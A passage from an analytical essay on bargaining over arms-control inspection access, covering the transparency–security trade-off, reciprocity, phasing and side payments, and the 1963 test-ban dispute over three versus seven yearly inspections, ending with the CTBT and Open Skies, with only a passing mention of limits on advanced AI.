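# Trading verification access for concessions: from nuclear inspections to limits on AI

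## Why states disagree about how much inspection is enough, and what they can trade

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, test or keep. Almost all of them raise the question of verification, which is how each party checks that the other is complying. Some verification needs no permission. A government can use its own satellites, seismic sensors and signals collection, which diplomats call national technical means, without entering the other's territory. The rest requires the other government to agree to admit inspectors to its factories, allow aircraft over its bases or declare what it holds. The further a measure reaches into a country's sites, data and secrets, the more intrusive it is.

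Rivals who both want a limit often disagree about how intrusive inspections should be. The state asking for access (the inspecting side) wants more than the state that must grant it (the inspected side) will allow. When inspection is mutual, each state is on both sides. Agreements between rivals are uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

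When a dispute over access is holding up an agreement, negotiators can try mutual access, access that changes in steps, or payment. Governments have tried all three in nuclear and military talks since the 1960s. The same difficulty now appears in work on limits for advanced AI, such as Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026).

### Access reassures one side and exposes the other

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why states reach so few agreements. A state's weapons programmes can be easier to observe than its resolve, so a government that is keeping its word can prove it by letting the other side inspect them. Both sides would then save the cost of an arms race, so it is puzzling that governments so often refuse.

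Coe and Vaynman argue that an inspector sees more than the treaty covers. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base, or what other forces the host has and in what condition. The same visit that raises the chance of catching a violation also weakens the host. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they use a model of bargaining between two states to determine when it prevents a deal.

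In the model one state can arm secretly and the other can watch. In each period secret arming costs the first state k and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring catches the attempt with probability τ. The deal holds only if cheating costs the cheat at least as much as it brings:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and it is also the largest reward that the watching state can offer for compliance. G is what the new weapons are worth to the arming state, minus what it would get if the deal broke down. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. The left side of the inequality is the reward that a cheat should expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. More access raises τ, so the inequality sets a minimum level of access.

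The access a host will accept also has a maximum. Too much access can expose so much that the inspecting side would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons that exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. A host that foresees this will refuse. Agreement is possible when the minimum is below this maximum, but if exposure rises too steeply with access, no level of access meets both conditions.

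In the model, if access exposed nothing, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. The temptation to cheat matters mainly because it increases the access required. A few hidden nuclear weapons change the balance much less under a limit of a hundred than under a limit of zero, so the higher limit needs less access.

Coe and Vaynman's most vivid case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction involved sites that mattered to Saddam Hussein's own safety, especially his palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. He lived in the palaces, which were also big enough to hide weapons work, and the security office was responsible for both guarding him and concealing the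 weapons programmes. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Many senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

The recordings are good evidence of what the Iraqi leadership feared. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That claim is harder to accept, because it assumes that weapons were the main American reason for invading.

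Inspection can expose weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for land and air forces. Conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military use quickly, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain refused to admit them. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Inspections would have shown France, which counted on a British guarantee against Germany, how little military strength Britain had to back it.

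Coe and Vaynman stress military exposure as the drawback of inspection, and they regard the budget for inspectors as negligible beside the cost of arming. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that negotiators also tried to protect commercial secrets, limit disruption and expense, keep their industries competitive and preserve national sovereignty.

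### "Adequate" verification is a political judgment

Engineers can estimate how likely a given set of sensors and inspections is to miss a violation, but they cannot settle how much of that risk a government should accept. A government's tolerance of undetected cheating is the highest chance of missed violations at which it will still sign an agreement. This tolerance varies between countries and between successive governments of the same country.

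In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (2019) traces how the American standard for verification changed. In the first decade of the nuclear age, US negotiators wanted proof that intrusive inspections would work before they would accept any limits, and some demanded "foolproof" verification. In the early 1960s, strategists around Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued for "adequate" verification, meaning enough to deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent damage to national security. National technical means could often meet that standard. The Reagan administration then asked for "effective" verification, a much stricter test under which even low-level cheating mattered. Gallagher argues that these standards depended on beliefs about Soviet intentions and about whether a small nuclear advantage had any value, which no technical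 study could have settled.

The history of SALT, the US–Soviet strategic arms limitation talks of the 1970s, supports her. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported favorably on Soviet compliance. Krass's study for SIPRI, *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), points out that the Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and emphatically rejected the agreements. Krass concludes that no general standard exists for how much verification is enough, and that governments negotiate an answer for each agreement. He defends one standard as workable, the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. American officials have a similar rule, the Baker–Nitze test. Under either standard, somebody still has to decide which violations are significant. *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, from New Paradigms Forum, says the Baker–Nitze test leaves only a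 small margin for error when the aim is to stop a country from getting nuclear weapons at all.

Some people who help decide how much inspection is enough do not want an agreement. Gallagher describes Reagan officials who insisted on on-site inspection because they were confident that Moscow would never accept it. In her earlier dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), she found that agreement on verification came when the key players at home and abroad wanted an accord and thought that workable checks would impose tolerable burdens. Opponents deliberately made verification harder to design. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, likewise conclude that technical arguments served political ends in the US–Soviet talks of 1982 to 1990 on checking two nuclear test agreements. The two countries had been observing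 both agreements since 1977.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspections exposed little, each side could grant enough of them to satisfy the other's hawks. That seems right for hawks who want assurance, but it does not explain why some officials chose a demand because the other side would reject it, or why three administrations considered SALT well verified and the next considered it badly verified. The two accounts are probably more compatible than they sound, because the trade-off largely determines how much the host risks by accepting each inspection, while politics largely determines how many inspections the other government insists on.

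### Reciprocity, phasing and side payments

No authority above the two governments can enforce what they sign. Keohane (1986) makes the general point in *Reciprocity in international relations* that cooperation between states has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. An offer that closes the gap between them must therefore leave each side better off than walking away, and this must remain true after inspections begin.

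Reciprocity in inspections means that each side grants the other the same access, or access that both agree is equivalent. It is a form of what Keohane calls specific reciprocity, an exchange of items of equivalent value between particular partners, as opposed to looser obligations within a group. Equivalence is hard to establish because ten visits each way may reveal much more to one side than to the other. During the Cold War the United States thought that its open society already gave the Soviet Union much of what inspectors would find, which is partly why Washington pressed for inspections and Moscow resisted them. In a 1951 report, the CIA tried to work out which side would gain more from the incidental information that inspectors picked up.

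Phasing divides access, limits or rewards into steps, each depending on the previous step or on a date. To explain the reasoning, the economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives too. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, and since both can see this, they may never agree. If they split the million into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

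Phasing also lets states combine some disarmament with some inspection in a series of small steps, which bears on their old dispute over which should come first. In Krass's summary, the Americans saw a promise to disarm without controls as an empty gesture, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as espionage.

A side payment is something of value that a state receives for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse, such as money, fuel, technology or relief from sanctions. When the payment is a concession on another subject of negotiation, the arrangement is usually called issue linkage. Schelling illustrates it with two projects, each of which costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A won't build either alone, so B ends up paying for both. But if B can offer to build one on condition that A builds the other, and can convincingly threaten to build neither otherwise, A will agree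 because it gets 4 for a cost of 3. Schelling also points out that once unrelated subjects are on the same agenda, a party can use one of them for extortion. A government may therefore have good reasons to keep its inspection talks separate.

### An illustrative bargain

The following example is fictitious except for the numbers three and seven, which come from the Soviet and American positions on yearly inspections in 1963.

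Suppose an agreement is worth 9 to the inspected side, and each inspection does it 3 in harm through exposed secrets and disruption. Three inspections use up the whole 9, so without payment it accepts three at most. The inspecting side insists on at least seven and values an agreement with seven at 20. Seven inspections would leave the inspected side with 9 − 21, a loss of 12, so the talks fail without a payment, even though an agreement would make the two sides together 8 better off. Any payment between 12 and 20 suits both, though they may haggle over the amount.

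Now suppose the inspected side loses 5 from each inspection. Seven inspections take away 35, leaving it 26 worse off under the agreement. The other side would have to compensate it by at least 26 for an agreement worth only 20 to itself, so no amount of compensation would satisfy both. In Coe and Vaynman's severe trade-off, too, the two sides together need more from the deal to stay in it than the deal produces.

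Either each inspection must then do less harm to the host, or there must be fewer inspections. Seven inspections become feasible again if the harm from each falls to about 4.1. Five inspections at 5 each would leave the host with a loss of 16, which a payment could cover if the inspecting side were willing to accept five and still valued the agreement at 16 or more. To reduce the harm, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. This helps only if both sides trust the third party, and the American penetration of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a host might not. Better remote sensors could also reduce the need for visits.

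Reciprocity also changes the sums. If the cost is again 3 and the inspected side makes seven return visits to its rival, each worth 1 to it, those visits recover only 7 of the 12, and a payment must still cover the other 5. The rival also bears the cost of hosting. If that is 1 per visit, its 20 falls to 13, which still covers the payment. If it is 3 per visit, the total is 21 and the rival would rather have no agreement. Return visits add to the joint gain only when a visit is worth more to the visitor than it costs the host, which is hard to achieve when both countries have a lot to hide.

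The timing of payment matters because a state that already has all the money has less reason to comply. Suppose the inspecting side pays 12 in four instalments of 3, each after a further stage of compliance. Suppose also that cheating gains 5, that the payer always notices and stops paying, and that we can ignore the costs of later inspections. After the first instalment, a state that cheats would give up the remaining 9 to gain 5. After the second, it would give up 6. After the third, it would give up only 3, so it would gain more by cheating than by complying.

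Splitting the same money into smaller instalments does not remove this weak spot, because at some point less than 5 will remain. The payer can instead hold more back until the end. Instalments of 2, 2, 2 and 6 leave 10, 8 and 6 outstanding after the first three payments, always more than cheating would gain. The parties can also divide the gain from cheating along with the payment, as in Schelling's Red Cross example. If they can arrange the stages so that no single violation gains more than 2, a last instalment of 3 is enough. After the last instalment, some other continuing benefit has to keep the inspected side honest.

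### Imperfect detection, domestic opponents and broken promises

The instalment example assumes that the payer catches every violation. Real inspectors miss some, so a state that cheats expects to lose less than the full amount outstanding. With 9 outstanding, inspectors need a better than 56% chance of catching a violation that gains 5. With 6 outstanding, they need more than 83%. Money and inspections can therefore partly substitute for each other, because a larger outstanding reward allows a deal to work with less inspection. Coe and Vaynman's inequality has the same property. False alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because compliance is worth less if the payer sometimes stops paying a state that has complied.

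The example also gives each country a single set of preferences, when in practice a legislature, a ministry or the armed forces may be able to block the deal. Gallagher argues that after the New START treaty of 2010 between the United States and Russia, any further agreement the Obama administration could get ratified at home was unlikely to be acceptable abroad. Domestic critics can prevent a deal just by asking for better verification. If they raise the minimum from seven inspections to ten, at 3 each, the inspected side's loss grows from 12 to 21. If the agreement is still worth only 20 to the inspecting side, no payment would leave both sides better off. Domestic upheaval can also help, however. Vaynman finds that a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to agreement, and that states that had expected deception from a rival may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive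 verification.

Finally, the payer may break its promise. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* observes that the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state cannot credibly promise more than the deal is worth to it, because it would then have reason to renege. In the example, a promise of 25 would not be credible, and the payer may later break even a promise below 20. The schedule of 2, 2, 2 and 6 protects the payer by holding back half the money, but the inspected side must wait for that half until after it has admitted most of the inspectors. If the payer has by then learned most of what it wanted to know, the remaining inspections may be worth less to it than 6. The inspected side can refuse further inspections if the payments stop, but it cannot recover the information it has already revealed.

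## The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year

The numbers in the example above come from talks between 1958 and 1963 in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. By the spring of 1963, the two Western governments wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August, the three countries signed a treaty that left underground tests legal and so needed no inspectors.

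Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. Public fear of the radioactive fallout pushed the three governments towards a ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 control posts. They expected it to detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and nine in ten underground tests of at least five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The three governments then stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated. The Soviet Union ended the pause on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

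### Why an underground test could pass for an earthquake

A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris and sends out sound waves that other countries can detect from far away. Distant stations receive only seismic waves from a well-buried test, and these look much like the waves from an earthquake. In a joint statement in April 1962, the American and British governments said that instruments could record and locate a disturbance, but that in a great many cases scientists could not tell whether it was natural. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's exchanges reprints the statement.

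The first ground movement recorded at each station helped seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes the ground outwards on all sides, while a slipping fault pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. But in a weak event, background noise can hide that movement. Depth was another clue, because nobody can bury a bomb tens of kilometres down. Some weak, shallow events could still have been either, and the Western governments wanted to send a team to the site of each one to look for signs of a test.

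American estimates of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests each year varied widely. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that the number was far higher than the Geneva scientists had assumed. In July 1959 the White House science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told President Eisenhower that inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 events a year, or they would have almost no chance of identifying even one of a series of small tests. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet negotiators had rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

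Around the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, argued that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavity. A ten-kiloton explosion would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Several officials thought the scheme impractical, but it held up in theory. In his *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* (1963), the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, complained that whenever a solution seemed near, somebody found a new scientific theory, and he gave the "big hole" as his example.

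### How the numbers came down

In the first years of the talks, the Soviet Union insisted on what amounted to a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that the three governments agree on a quota, a fixed number of inspections in a given period, so that they would not have to vote on each one. He added that the number need not be large. A quota would let the inspecting side visit a site without first persuading anyone that an event was suspicious, and the inspected side would know the maximum number of visits it had to allow.

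American officials were then discussing a hundred inspections a year. By May 1960 they had settled on inspecting 20 percent of the unidentified events above a certain magnitude, or about 20 a year. The Soviet Union first proposed a number, three a year, on 26 July 1960, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966). That November the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said no inspection could take place until the first group of control posts was complete, which he expected would take four years. The Western governments wanted inspections to start after two.

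| Period | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | about 20 a year | 3 |
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | number left open | none |

Arthur Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, explained the range of 12 to 20 inspections a year in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. The West wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, so the West would raise the number at the same rate, up to 20 inspections for 100 events. Better instruments then allowed Washington to lower its demand to between eight and ten.

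The figure of seven inspections a year had a looser basis. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (FAS Newsletter, 1963) reported that witnesses told a congressional committee in March 1963 that about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. National seismic stations could definitely identify 20 of them and find some signs of an earthquake in another 75, leaving the remaining 75 unidentified. The old rule of inspecting one in five unidentified events would have produced fifteen inspections. Officials justified seven by arguing that many of the unidentified events would look less suspicious because of their location, such as under deep water, or because of what intelligence agencies knew.

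### What Khrushchev believed Washington had offered

Khrushchev again accepted inspections on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when he offered two or three a year in a letter to President Kennedy. He said he was making the offer because he understood that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York on 30 October that the United States would be satisfied with two to four.

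In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten inspections. Kennedy had hoped Moscow would match this reduction in the American figure by raising its own.

In Dean's account, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections at Soviet invitation. Dean refused, but said Moscow would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted obligatory inspections. They met again the day after the November elections, and Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same numbers. He reminded Dean that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean answered that this meant closer to eight or ten. Kuznetsov said there could be no agreement in that case.

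Dean's aide, Alexander Akalovsky, supported his account, but Burr and Montford report that no American record of the October conversation exists. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean said that no interpreter was present and that he had asked for only two of the eight to ten inspections to be in areas without regular earthquakes. The word "small" and the number two may both have come up, which could have started the misunderstanding. Dean's account of the November meeting, if accurate, makes a simple misunderstanding harder to accept, because Kuznetsov had then heard the figure of eight to ten about six weeks before Khrushchev wrote his letter. Macmillan wondered whether Soviet officials had misreported what they heard, and Khrushchev may also have found the lower figure useful.

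The Soviet side had a second source. In December 1962, Khrushchev sent Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor visiting Moscow, to see an associate named Zhukov. Zhukov claimed that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Cousins told Secretary of State Dean Rusk about his Moscow conversations, and Rusk wrote them up in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review*.

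Kennedy answered in general terms. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* (April 1963), he wrote that all his senior representatives had assured him they had never indicated such a position, and he called the affair an honest misunderstanding. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner said that the exact number had not really mattered and that five would have been a good compromise. With those views, he could easily have sounded more flexible in private than his government was, but this is a guess, since only Zhukov's version of the conversation has details.

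Whoever was at fault, the refusal hurt Khrushchev. Zhukov told Cousins that Khrushchev needed results to show for his policy of seeking agreement with the West, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". Wiesner recalled that Khrushchev later told an American reporter he had made no further concession because he did not dare return to the Politburo, where his colleagues would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool. By 6 March 1963, when Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, agreeing to a fourth would have done him some political damage at home regardless of what the inspectors saw.

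Khrushchev also feared what inspectors would see. In his memoirs he wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which is the kind of exposure Coe and Vaynman describe. His fear had some basis. Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country, and in the autumn of 1962 Soviet security caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to American and British intelligence. The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors to its missile sites only under the INF Treaty of 1987.

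### Macmillan's arithmetic

Macmillan wrote to Kennedy on 16 March 1963 to persuade him to try again. He assumed that Soviet territory produced about 25 unidentified events of magnitude 4 or more each year. If one of them is a test and inspectors choose at random, their chance of picking it is the number of inspections divided by 25, or 28% with seven inspections, 20% with five and 12% with three. Macmillan rounded these to nearly one in four, one in five and one in nine, though 12% is closer to one in eight.

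He added that the West would have a better chance against a series of tests. If three of the 25 events are tests and the other 22 are earthquakes, the probability that three inspections all fall on earthquakes is 22/25 × 21/24 × 20/23, or 67%. The chance of catching at least one test is then 33%. The same calculation gives 50.4% for five inspections and 64.5% for seven. The last column of the table uses the 75 unidentified events that witnesses had described to Congress that month.

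| Inspections a year | One test among 25 events | At least one of three tests among 25 | One test among 75 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | 64.5% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 50.4% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 33.0% | 4.0% |

All these figures assume that each test shows up among the unidentified events, that the inspecting side uses its whole quota, and that a team sent to the right place always identifies the test. The last assumption is optimistic. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an on-site inspection had a very small chance of success. If a team at the right place recognised a test only half the time, seven inspections would have a 14% chance of catching a single test.

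Assuming that inspectors would choose events at random errs in the other direction, because they would go first to the events that looked most suspicious. Kennedy had pointed out to Khrushchev that an unidentified event in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious.

A quota also lets a country plan when to cheat. Macmillan saw that the Soviet Union could test at the end of the year, when the West had no inspections left. The West could guard against this by keeping some in reserve, but then it would have fewer to use. Dean had told Kuznetsov that two or three inspections would amount to one, since the West could never risk having none left.

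A 12% chance of being caught may or may not deter a government, depending, as in the instalment example, on what it would lose if caught. To deter a single test, the loss would have to be at least 3.6 times the gain with seven inspections, 5 times with five, and 8.3 times with three. Macmillan thought the loss would be large, because Moscow would face public disgrace and forfeit other benefits of the agreement. Critics in Washington put the gain much higher, because they feared that a few secret tests would give the Soviet Union a warhead for shooting down missiles. People who agreed on every percentage in the table could therefore still disagree about how many inspections were needed.

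### Ideas for closing the gap

The simplest compromise was to split the difference at five. Kennedy had authorised William Foster, the head of his disarmament agency, to settle at that number during talks in January 1963. Foster and the Soviet envoys held ten meetings that month. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that they exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise. But the Soviet side would not discuss any number above three and ended the meetings on 31 January. Macmillan did not want to offer five publicly without knowing that Khrushchev would accept it, because a rejection would damage Kennedy politically.

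Several proposals changed the timing of inspections without changing the average number. Macmillan suggested carrying over some unused inspections from one year to the next. Testing after the year's quota had run out would then be riskier, provided some inspections remained from earlier years. He called these flexible inspections "bisques", after the extra strokes that a weaker player in some games may take at any time. He also expected seismic instruments to improve, so he thought the West would need fewer inspections later and should avoid fixing a high number permanently.

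In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy liked the idea and was ready to accept either a quota covering several years or an annual quota from which inspections could be "borrowed" for use in succeeding years. This borrowing was close to Macmillan's carry-over. Using next year's inspections early would help more against a sudden burst of tests. A quota covering several years allows both carrying inspections over and using them early.

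A quota of 21 inspections over seven years would keep to Moscow's average of three a year but let the West make seven in a year when it was worried. Its chance of catching one of three tests would then rise from 33% to 64.5%. The West would have fewer inspections left for the other years, but a government planning to cheat could not know which years those would be. If the West used the whole quota early, however, that government could simply wait until then to test.

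The eight non-aligned countries at the Geneva disarmament conference were promoting such a quota, and in April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan raised it with Khrushchev. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), a report in the newspaper The Press, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. The State Department replied that the ambassadors had not discussed a specific number.

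Unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes", might have replaced some of the inspections. Soviet and American scientists had discussed them at an unofficial conference in September 1962. The instruments would sit in sealed underground vaults and record earthquakes close to where they happened. If their data had let analysts rule out ten of Macmillan's 25 events, three inspections would have had a 20% chance of catching a single test, the same as five inspections without the boxes. Estimates given to Congress of how much the boxes would improve the identification of events ranged from 15% to 60%.

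Moscow offered three such stations. Kennedy objected that they would lie outside the main earthquake zones and asked for several around Kamchatka and Tashkent. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. This was one of the few points on which the two sides visibly moved closer, though the United States reportedly wanted seven to ten stations.

Washington also tried to make each visit less harmful to the host. Kennedy told Khrushchev that he would accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. Soviet authorities could control the journey as long as inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place and could work freely within a limited area. Kennedy thought the two sides could also make some arrangement for an event near a sensitive military base. Dean had suggested that scientists from both sides distribute the detection stations, and probably the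 inspections too, so that only a few would be in the Soviet heartland. Later negotiators would use the term "managed access" for such rules, which let the host shield unrelated secrets during an inspection. Khrushchev did not offer more inspections in response.

Kennedy also assured Khrushchev that the Soviet Union would have the same right to inspect the sites of suspicious events in the United States. Khrushchev seems to have valued this little, perhaps because American society was already so open.

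Only Macmillan proposed offering the Soviet Union something substantial beyond the test ban itself. He wanted to link the ban to an agreement against the "dissemination" of nuclear weapons, as he called it, under which nuclear powers would not give weapons or knowledge to others and the rest would not accept them. He expected this to appeal to Soviet leaders because they feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. It would also help deter Soviet violations of the test ban, since they would put West Germany's nuclear restraint at risk. Kennedy worried that if two difficult problems were tied together, neither would be solved. He also doubted that Moscow would sign, because it objected to American plans for a NATO nuclear force that included West Germany. The joint letter that he and Macmillan sent in April mentioned such an agreement as something that might follow soon after a test ban, which gave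 Khrushchev much less reason to accept extra inspections in return for it.

### The order of agreement, and the Senate

Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of yearly inspections first and said everything else would then be easy. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, replied that they could hardly settle the number before settling most of the other matters, and admitted that the talks had reached an impasse.

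Both positions made sense. Seven inspections would reveal little if the host could refuse some of them, keep the teams out of important areas or delay them until the evidence was gone. When Kuznetsov read out Khrushchev's memorandum, Dean could not tell whether it gave inspectors a right to visit at all. Moscow had reason to fear that it would spend months conceding details about access and then find the Western number unchanged. Macmillan did not think the Soviet refusal was a trick. He argued that the world would blame Moscow if it agreed on a number and then wrecked the treaty over procedures.

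The two Western leaders also noted in their April letter that neither side wanted to give up a point of substance without a finished treaty in return. Schelling's Red Cross example describes the same difficulty, with each donor waiting for the other. The leaders proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow who could settle all the issues at once.

Kennedy also had reason to stay at seven because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Wiesner recalled that senators had threatened to block this one. The FAS Newsletter reprinted a letter from Senator Thomas Dodd, who argued that five years of Western concessions had left the inspection system an empty shell, and that the Soviet Union could secretly develop decisive new weapons.

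Other opponents wanted to continue testing, and more inspections would not have answered their objection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only an energetic test programme in all environments could give the United States superiority in every area of nuclear weapons technology. Edward Teller, a former director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, supported further tests and also argued that the Soviet Union could evade any ban.

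Wiesner said that most of Kennedy's advisers never expected to carry out even one inspection. They wanted the right to inspect mainly to keep opponents at home from claiming that the Russians were testing and that nobody could prove otherwise. On this account, the minimum number of inspections depended on what senators would believe, and Kennedy may have misjudged them or their voters. When he toured the country after signing the limited treaty, he found great enthusiasm for it. Wiesner thought he would have fought harder for a complete ban had he known this earlier.

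### A treaty without inspectors

An alternative had been available since August 1962, when the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties, one banning all tests and one banning them only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Governments could check the limited ban with their own instruments from outside Soviet territory. Khrushchev rejected it at first, but in a speech in East Berlin on 2 July 1963 he accused the West of using inspection to gather intelligence and proposed a ban in the same three environments.

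The American envoy Averell Harriman and the British envoy Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July. When they raised the complete test ban, Khrushchev withdrew even his earlier offer of two or three inspections a year. The negotiators then finished the limited treaty within ten days. Washington gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return Moscow accepted a withdrawal clause. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman and Hailsham would not make the test ban depend on it.

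The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after the White House met their conditions on nuclear testing and better national means of monitoring the treaty. American and Soviet testing moved underground, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

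The two sides were closer than their public positions suggested. In January, Kennedy would have settled for five inspections a year, two more than the Soviets offered. On Macmillan's assumptions, five inspections would have given a 20% chance of catching a single test, and three a 12% chance. It seems unlikely that three governments gave up a complete ban over that difference alone. Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented an agreement even after a compromise on the number.

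Soviet behaviour suggests that the number of inspections was not Khrushchev's main concern. A quota spread over several years offered him a way to keep his average of three a year and still let the West claim something better, but he withdrew his offer. By July he probably no longer wanted a treaty with inspectors on any terms then available, though his position may have been less fixed four months earlier. Kennedy suspected at the time that Khrushchev had too many other troubles, especially the quarrel with China, to make another concession. Nobody tested whether a firm promise about West Germany would have changed his mind.

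The limited treaty required no inspections, which also made a compromise between three and seven less attractive. It gave both leaders a success without the visits that Khrushchev feared or the Senate fight over verification that Kennedy expected. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, still thought a complete ban would favour the United States, but he noted that a limited one would let it test underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

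### A vote on each inspection

Governments returned to the complete ban after the Cold War. In 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has no inspection quota. A member that suspects a test may request an inspection, using data from a worldwide monitoring network or from its own national technical means. If at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote in favour, the inspection goes ahead and the inspected state may not refuse it.

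The negotiators thus returned to voting, which Khrushchev had proposed a quota to avoid, but gave no single state a veto. With no quota, a cheat cannot wait for the year's inspections to run out, and a compliant host need not admit teams merely because a rival has visits left to use. But a state that wants an inspection must persuade 29 other council members, some of which may be friendly to the suspect. There should be fewer doubtful events to argue about than in 1963. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability.

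The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, because all 44 states listed in one of its annexes must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most of the monitoring network is still running, and it recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the Executive Council, which would vote on inspections, will not exist until the remaining states ratify.

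## Equal overflight quotas under the Open Skies Treaty

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Khrushchev refused. The idea returned in 1989 and became the Treaty on Open Skies, under which the United States, Russia and more than twenty other countries began flying over each other's territory in 2002. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

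### Why Moscow refused in 1955

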